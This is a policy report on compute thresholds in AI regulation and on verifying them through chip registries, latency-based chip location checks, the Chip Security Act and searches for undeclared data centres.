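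The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model, so each update adds to the compute total. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, it applies a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach these levels. The cheap fine-tuning that removed Llama 2 Chat's safety training would fall far below them.

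The Frontier Model Forum's approach to variants is more lenient. When a developer makes several versions of one foundation model that each exceed a threshold, it would report only the best one in each six-month period. This avoids a lot of duplicate testing, but the developer may choose which version is "best", and the most capable version overall might not be the most dangerous.

### The thresholds in law

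| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Public transparency report and incident reports; a safety framework and risk assessments for large developers | California Office of Emergency Services |
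| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's | New York Department of Financial Services |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports on training, security and safety tests | US federal government |

The EU has two compute thresholds. The Commission treats the lower one, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A model that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather is exempt, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The rule therefore exempts many harmless systems, but also specialised scientific models, some of which could be dangerous.

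The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The provider must estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The notification includes the total, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. Models whose weights are published under an open licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

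The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safety measures are not grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. These duties have applied since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the changes include postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

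California's threshold is ten times as high. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself.

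This law's requirements depend on a developer's revenue as well as its compute. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state government summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to these developers, so a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has duties under the law but wouldn't face those penalties for ignoring them.

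New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also explicitly covered distilled models, according to an article on JD Supra. The amended law adopts California's $500 million revenue test, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives its compute threshold as 10²⁶ operations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that enforcement starts in January 2027, with penalties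 of up to $1 million per violation.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to these laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the same firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 established the 10²⁶ threshold in American policy. The order also required reports on clusters with fast enough networking and a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal law has replaced its thresholds.

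### Who checks the totals

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own figures or voluntary cooperation, and that none can independently verify those figures by technical means. California doesn't require developers to report the compute total. A company decides for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations, and the state would need other evidence, such as a whistleblower's report, to question that decision.

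The EU is better placed, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They could compare a declared total with the provider's hardware records and reject an implausible figure, though it's hard to see how they would find a large batch of synthetic data that a developer had left out.

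The permitted inaccuracy also makes borderline cases hard to police. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could, with a 30% margin, have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵. This matters little for the largest developers, whose models are far above the threshold, but more for companies that plan a run to finish just below it.

Cloud providers could supply a rough outside check. *Governing Through the Cloud (2024)* points out that a customer's total compute is an upper limit on what any one of its jobs could have used. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a year can do at most 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations with 8-bit numbers, so it can't have passed the 10²⁶ threshold on those machines. A provider can rule out small customers this way without looking at their code or data. For a large customer, the check shows only that a run above the threshold was possible. Customers can also split their work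 between several providers.

### How many models pass

Grok 4 passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and the largest training runs of 2026 were probably around 10²⁷. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025. There is no reliable count for late 2026, because leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use, but the number must be considerably higher.

Newer hardware has quickly made the fixed thresholds outdated. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under two and a half hours and the US threshold in about a day. A company without such a machine could reach the EU threshold by running about 4,800 H100s for a month.

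The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP. When a provider contests its status, the Commission considers how far the model is above that threshold. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026, about a fiftieth as much as the leaders, could make a good case for exemption. As more such developers appear, these cases will take up more of a small office's time. Erben and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

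California has no automatic adjustment either. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must also consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered, a welcome criterion because they cannot do so under the present definition.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

The thresholds date from when pre-training took most of the compute used to make a model. In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training on them takes about 6 more. If the developer trains on every attempt, 6ND omits a quarter of the compute. If it generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one, the total is 26 operations per parameter for each training token, and 6ND omits more than three-quarters.

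The Commission's general rule should capture all of this, and California's law names reinforcement learning explicitly, so a developer that follows either law properly will count much of the new compute. A harder problem is that a FLOP used for reinforcement learning may add more capability than one used for pre-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that, if this continues at larger scales, a future model could stay well below a threshold and still far exceed the capabilities that lawmakers had in mind. OpenAI already trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the newer and better model.

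Epoch AI also lists distillation, synthetic data and reward models as uses of compute that existing measures miss. The Commission's rules now count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but they still exclude the compute used to train teacher models and reward models.

Inference for users doesn't count towards any of these totals, even when longer reasoning makes the model more capable. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁶ to write 100,000. Anyone with enough chips can generate the longer responses or run thousands of copies at once.

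A threshold on hardware would cover large-scale use of models better than one on training. *Training Compute Thresholds* distinguishes limits on a training run from limits on possessing computing infrastructure, which an owner can use to train models or to run them. Executive Order 14110's rule for large clusters was of the second kind. Such a rule lets regulators identify who could run a dangerous model on a large scale, but not which model they run.

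### Filters and alternatives

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as an initial filter fits some of these laws better than others. A compute threshold can include models that don't warrant regulation and miss models that do, and a good law needs a way to correct both mistakes. Under the EU's law, providers can contest the presumption for a model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

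California's law defines a frontier model by training compute, with no adjustment for capability. A foundation model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier model under the law, however capable it is, and one trained with more is a frontier model even if it is mediocre. The legislature recognised part of this problem, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day need further legislation. The lack of adjustment matters less while the duties are mostly about disclosure, but it would matter a great deal if a state used the same definition to decide which models need approval.

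Many supporters of compute thresholds would like to rely more on capability. The Frontier Model Forum prefers thresholds based on what models can do, once the methods are mature, and until then treats compute as one of several triggers for testing. The European Commission may also add benchmarks. California already combines the approaches to some extent. Compute determines which models the law covers, revenue determines which companies have the heavier duties, and those companies define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Letting companies define these thresholds is the weak step, because they can choose ones that their models are unlikely to reach soon.

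A revenue threshold is simple to check and protects small firms, but it measures past sales. A company that has raised billions from investors and sells almost nothing could pay for a training run of 10²⁷ operations and still have only the lighter duties. A threshold based on spending would cover that company. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. As computing got cheaper, the cost test would gradually have exempted larger models.

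New York's original $100 million test counted a developer's combined spending on frontier models, so it mattered less how that spending was divided among them. The amended law lost this advantage. A threshold on all of a developer's AI compute would also include the teacher models, failed runs and experiments that are now left out. It would need an exemption for companies that use a great deal of computing for harmless purposes. But a regulator could check it more easily than a total for one model, because the regulator could use cloud providers' billing records without working out which model each chip-hour went to.

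## Tracking AI chips from factory to data centre

Current laws mostly rely on developers to report their compute figures accurately. An agreement between rival states would need verification, which means checking that a party follows the rules without relying on its word. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten divided verification into three tasks: bringing new chips under oversight as they leave the factory, finding hidden chips, and monitoring the chips inspectors already know about.

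Tracking AI chips looks like the most manageable task because so few companies make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally bar chips and chipmaking machines from leaving the system, and any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. If this worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began, since no new ones could reach a secret site later.

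Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be enough today, but they assess only technical feasibility and set aside law, commerce and national sovereignty. Those matter a great deal, because nobody could inspect or halt Huawei's separate manufacturing chain in China without the Chinese government's consent. They also leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. They expect secret factories to become feasible eventually, if dangerous models come to need so little hardware that simpler chips would be enough.

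### How a chip registry would work

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include ways to detect illegal chip trading. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, suggests that a registry might hold a unique identifier for each chip, the name of the company that bought it and the place or country where it runs. Mobile phones have a similar system, in which each phone has its own identifying number and a network can refuse to register a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones.

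Registration would start at the factory, where the maker would give each chip a serial number and store a secret cryptographic key in its silicon. The key is needed because smugglers relabel chips, which makes a printed number weak evidence of a chip's identity. Inspectors could compare the number of registered chips with the factory's test and packaging records. They could also check it against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, since each model of chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks.

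A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer and a distributor before it reaches a data centre. If the seller and the buyer both had to confirm each transfer, the registry would show within weeks any chip that had been sold but not received. The data centre's operator would record the installation, and the chip would use its key to prove that it was the one in the record.

Resold chips are harder to track, because the first buyer may lose track of the chip or cease to exist. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be the chip's designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

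Failed chips need similar care, because an owner could declare a working chip dead and sell it. If 5% of a fleet of a million H100s failed each year, the owner would write off 50,000 chips annually, enough to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The registry would therefore need proof that each dead chip had been destroyed or returned to the maker.

Spot checks would keep the records honest without anyone having to count every chip. If *m* of a site's *N* chips are missing and an inspector asks to see *n* chips chosen at random from the register, the chance of finding at least one gap is roughly:

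1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵐ

If 100 of the 10,000 chips registered at a site are missing, inspectors who sample 300 have a chance of 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one missing. If only ten are missing, the chance falls to 26%. But if someone took ten chips from each of a thousand such sites, inspectors who took the same sample at just twenty of them would have a more than 99% chance of finding a gap. The owner must not know the sample in advance, and inspectors have to check related sites at the same time, or the owner could move chips between them.

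### What public data already show

Outsiders can already name the owners of most AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to specific companies. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, like the total they come from. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones.

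The high share reflects how concentrated the market is more than anyone's ability to track chips. The five largest owners hold 71%, which would alone account for about 14 million of the 15.7 million. A registry would add little to what people know about those companies' total holdings. It would add much more about the 3.36 million. Most of these are presumably doing ordinary commercial work, but they would be enough for 70 clusters that could each train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in a month.

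Nobody has published a comparable count for 2026. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell us where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the same 20.2 million.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

A registry records where a chip ought to be. Site visits are the usual way to check, but BIS has few staff to make them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, as Crouse (2025) reports in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*.

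Location verification would let the chip itself supply evidence. IAPS compares three families of methods:

| Method | How it works | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | The chip works out its own position and reports it | 3–100 m | About $200 of equipment can fake the signal, which may not reach indoors |
| Nearby networks | The chip reports which phone masts or Wi-Fi routers it can detect | 50–500 m | The networks are insecure, and the chip usually needs an antenna |
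| Signal delay | A trusted server times the chip's reply | 10–1,000 km | It is imprecise and needs trusted servers in many places |

IAPS prefers signal delay, the least precise of the three, because it is the hardest to fake. It works as follows:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
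3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance that the signal could have covered.

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so for a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

distance ≤ 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km.

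The chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server, and is probably much closer, because cables take detours and both the network and the chip add delays. The chip can't prepare its reply in advance because the number is random. A smuggler could put another computer in the approved country to receive the challenge, but without the key it would have to forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for the answer. That adds delay, so it can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

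A very rough estimate of a chip's location is often enough for a regulator that only wants to know whether the chip is outside China. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, so a chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 19 milliseconds is not in China. Hanoi is much harder because it is only about 140 km from the border. The reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip needs to sign it.

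These limits assume ordinary fibre. Signals travel about 50% faster through the air or through special hollow fibre, which raises the 10-millisecond bound to 1,500 km. IAPS also warns about "dark fibre", unused cable that a company can lease for itself. A system that converts delays into distances using typical internet speeds would underestimate the distance between the server and a chip on such a fast private line. The verifier can avoid this mistake by using the physical speed limit instead, but it would then need to search a larger area or use more servers.

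### What the delay leaves out

A slow reply alone doesn't show where a chip is, because the chip may be in China or in Malaysia behind a congested connection. IAPS suggests watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual delay, which could mean somebody has moved it, although a change in network routing would look the same.

A missing reply is even harder to interpret. The chip may have been smuggled into a cluster with no internet connection, but it may also have broken down or be in a warehouse while its owner waits for a power connection. With a registry, investigators can at least see which company last had the chip and when it last replied. That may be enough to find a dishonest distributor, though probably not the chip. Regulators could go further and make chips stop working without regular checks, but this would be far more intrusive.

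The method also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted it from a chip could install it in another device in the approved country, and that device would pass every check.

Even an accurate location does not show who is using a chip or for what. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as separate things to verify. A Chinese company renting chips in a Malaysian data centre would pass a location check, as would a developer using chips in an approved building for a forbidden training run.

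For these reasons, CSET supports the method with reservations. It thinks the most robust and feasible option is a central system of timed challenges, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, ahead of video inspections or asking owners to post their chips in for checking. It expects such a system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. That view seems right. Timed replies can show that honest owners' chips are roughly where they should be, so inspectors can concentrate on visiting the other owners.

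### Prototypes and Nvidia's own software

Much of the necessary hardware is already in use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on Nvidia's H100, which can already prove its identity cryptographically. The landmark servers ran on Google's ordinary cloud service, so a verifier that trusts the cloud company about where the servers are might not need to build its own network. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

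The demonstration shows that existing chips can do this, but not how the system would perform with millions of chips on unreliable networks or against owners trying to defeat it.

Estimates of the cost vary with the design. IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the highest figure is about 60 cents a year for each of the 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Inspections to follow up the leads could easily cost more than the servers.

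Nvidia now has its own location software, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health of chips. Nvidia said that customers would install the software themselves, that it could read data but not change anything, and that the company's chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* cites a Reuters report that the software could also estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares the software's accuracy to that of locating a computer by its IP address.

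The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, runs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia, the program collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, which the chip signs with its built-in credentials. Once a day or on request, an Nvidia service compares these measurements with the expected values. These identity and integrity checks work only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although outside researchers ran their demonstration on the older H100. Millions of older chips would need a different check.

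On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS auditors. The tool covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, a tiny share of those in use. The announcement was a change from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). It came just before chief executive Jensen Huang faced questions in Congress. Huang had denied in May 2025 that there was any evidence of chip diversion, but told senators on 3 December 2026 that smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

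Smugglers would not have volunteered to use the tool, so making it compulsory fixes its most obvious problem. The neoclouds have a good reason to comply because they depend on Nvidia for their next order. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the new American rules were another hurdle but the company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. A shell company that plans to disappear after one delivery has no such incentive. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from sales that its own tool might show to be suspect. CSET proposes that an independent body certified by BIS run the servers instead.

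### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would turn these voluntary measures into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a matching bill, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The early draft excluded consumer hardware and didn't require a kill switch, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

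The revised bill requires exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The mechanism can be separate from the chip, and the Commerce Department could accept timed signals, company statements or periodic audits at the customer's site. A company's statement about its own chips provides almost no verification, while a timed reply with a valid signature is difficult to fake.

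Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's text with the original and finds that most of the deadlines have doubled:

| Requirement | Bill of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
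| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Use of the stronger mechanisms, if suitable | Commerce must require it | Commerce may require it, up to two years after the assessment |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore not be compulsory until about four years after the bill becomes law, though these are maximum periods and Commerce could act sooner. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits could follow a timetable, which would let a dishonest owner prepare. The wording doesn't rule out surprise visits, so a lot would depend on Commerce's detailed rules.

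Chip companies say lawmakers are moving too fast. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026, the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that nobody can test a system at global scale before deploying it. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that location software is "technically feasible to develop".

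Nvidia went further in private, says Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist and a cosponsor of the bill. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had reacted to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But independent experts had told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available, and Nvidia has since released a tool that does much of what the bill would require. The association's claim that tracking may be infeasible is no longer convincing, at least for roughly locating a cooperative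 customer's chips.

Its members argue more convincingly that foreign customers may not trust or want hardware that sends data to an American company or government. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. If enough buyers turned to Huawei, the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to track the hardware. That risk is modest for now because Huawei's chips are slower and its production is limited.

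The bill has advanced as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Beijing objected in July 2026 to the move to add it and two other export-control measures to the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. It includes all three measures, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The text still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The deadlines in the table come from the March version, which the negotiators were free to change.

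The March version would allow Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but wouldn't require it to. Rehman wants these records to be compulsory, partly because they could later help to verify a treaty. They would be a useful start, but a register of exports would leave out the chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, and those that Huawei makes and sells within China. Two governments that wanted to limit each other's AI development would have to register their own chips as well, and neither is likely to accept a registry or landmark servers that the other controls.

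## Finding data centres that were not declared

A registry covers only the chips entered in it. A government that joined an agreement could keep some of its existing chips in a building it never mentioned, so inspectors would also have to look for undeclared sites.

Some of the evidence is open to anyone with a satellite. The rest depends on help from the state under suspicion.

| Method | Evidence | Help needed from the other state | Main weakness |
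|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment, substations, building work | None | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Aircraft and drones | The same, in finer detail | Permission to fly over | A state with something to hide can refuse |
| Electricity records | A large load that hardly varies over the day | Access to utilities' data | A site may generate its own power |
| Permits, sales and company records | Owners, builders and suppliers | None for public records, access for private ones | Small sites leave few records |
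| Vibration and noise sensors | Fans, compressors, transformers | Usually access to the area | They can confirm a suspicion but can't search a country |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked computers | None | Other states can't easily check the findings |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Regular access to staff | Loyal or frightened staff may say nothing |

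### What shows from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts look for in images with a resolution of 50 cm or better. The main hall is a large, pale, flat-roofed building that could pass for a warehouse. The equipment around it is more distinctive: cooling towers with big round fans, long rows of backup generators, and a substation. Analysts can count the cooling units to estimate a site's power. For the first Colossus data centre in Memphis, this method gave an estimate of 200–500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

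Images can also contradict an owner's paperwork. The permits available to xAI (now SpaceXAI) at Colossus covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

The location of Colossus was already public, however. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because even very large ones may look too generic to identify. Construction is easier to spot, since land clearing, foundations, steelwork and roofing follow one another over months. Old images are also easier to get than new ones, so inspectors could check them for building work from before an agreement.

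Thermal imaging might also help find undeclared data centres. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, records heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which is probably fine enough to pick out warm roofs and chillers. The Federation lists testing this on data centres as future research.

### Electricity and records

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, presents electricity use as promising evidence of undeclared data centres. Even public satellite images show the transmission lines of industrial plants that use as much power as a large data centre. Utility records are less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments could share them with inspectors more readily. Inspectors could also check samples of chip sellers' records instead of reading them all.

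According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, power data would be much less useful for finding smaller sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW, and over 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI. Many searches would therefore lead to an ordinary business or a classified government network whose owner won't let anyone in.

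Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A steady load of 10 MW is a reason to visit a building, but it doesn't show that there are AI chips inside.

Public records are sparse even for data centres well above that size. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many data centres under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. Even after fully analysing a site, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell which company is using it.

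### How small a site can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signs weaken as a site gets smaller. The last column of the table adds the time each site would take to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 15 days |
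| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 4 years |

The largest of these sites stands out because its cooling is unusually large for the size of the building. The site fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling of a site a tenth of the size looks normal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

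That conclusion depends heavily on one test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could lie anywhere in that range.

A perfect score on large data centres also doesn't show how many other buildings the program would flag by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, a search of a million buildings would produce 10,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

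The limit is really one of power and cooling, so the computing that fits beneath it will grow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for four years, a 10 MW site could hold:

10,000 × 1.6⁴ ≈ 65,000 H100-equivalents.

Some proposed rules would cover clusters far smaller than satellites can find. MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). That is about one six-hundredth of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable.

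### Deliberate concealment

If a state actively hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They also suggest that perhaps a million of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would remain untraceable after a thorough search of ownership records, which would limit the size of any hidden cluster. This limit is too high to be much use, because a site with a million H100-equivalents would draw about a gigawatt and be very hard to miss. They say their estimates for concealed sites are highly uncertain.

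*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail whether a data centre could be hidden on the seabed. It finds that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could get enough power and cooling, but that repairs would be a severe problem. Technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule under the sea to replace a cable, and large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours.

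Once an underwater data centre was running, outsiders would struggle to find it. Satellites can't see that deep, and in most open coastal water the heat would disperse before it measurably warmed the surface. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5–20 km, usually inside the other state's territorial waters, and the hum of the transformers resembles that of wind farms and ships' generators. Construction would be much easier to notice, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships broadcast their positions.

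Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheating state would more likely build underground or inside what looks like an ordinary factory, where repairs are simple and deliveries attract no attention. Vibration sensors could help confirm an underground site, but only if inspectors already had a good idea where to put them.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer may not need a large site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds in a simulation that training across many small sites weakens rules that cover only large clusters, though it costs the developer more. The simulation extrapolates well beyond published experiments.

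Rahman recommends four responses, starting with a chip registry that includes location checks. Spreading out the work wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips in total. A good registry makes it harder to collect them unnoticed. Rahman rates the registry as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. The main gap is older chips without location checks.

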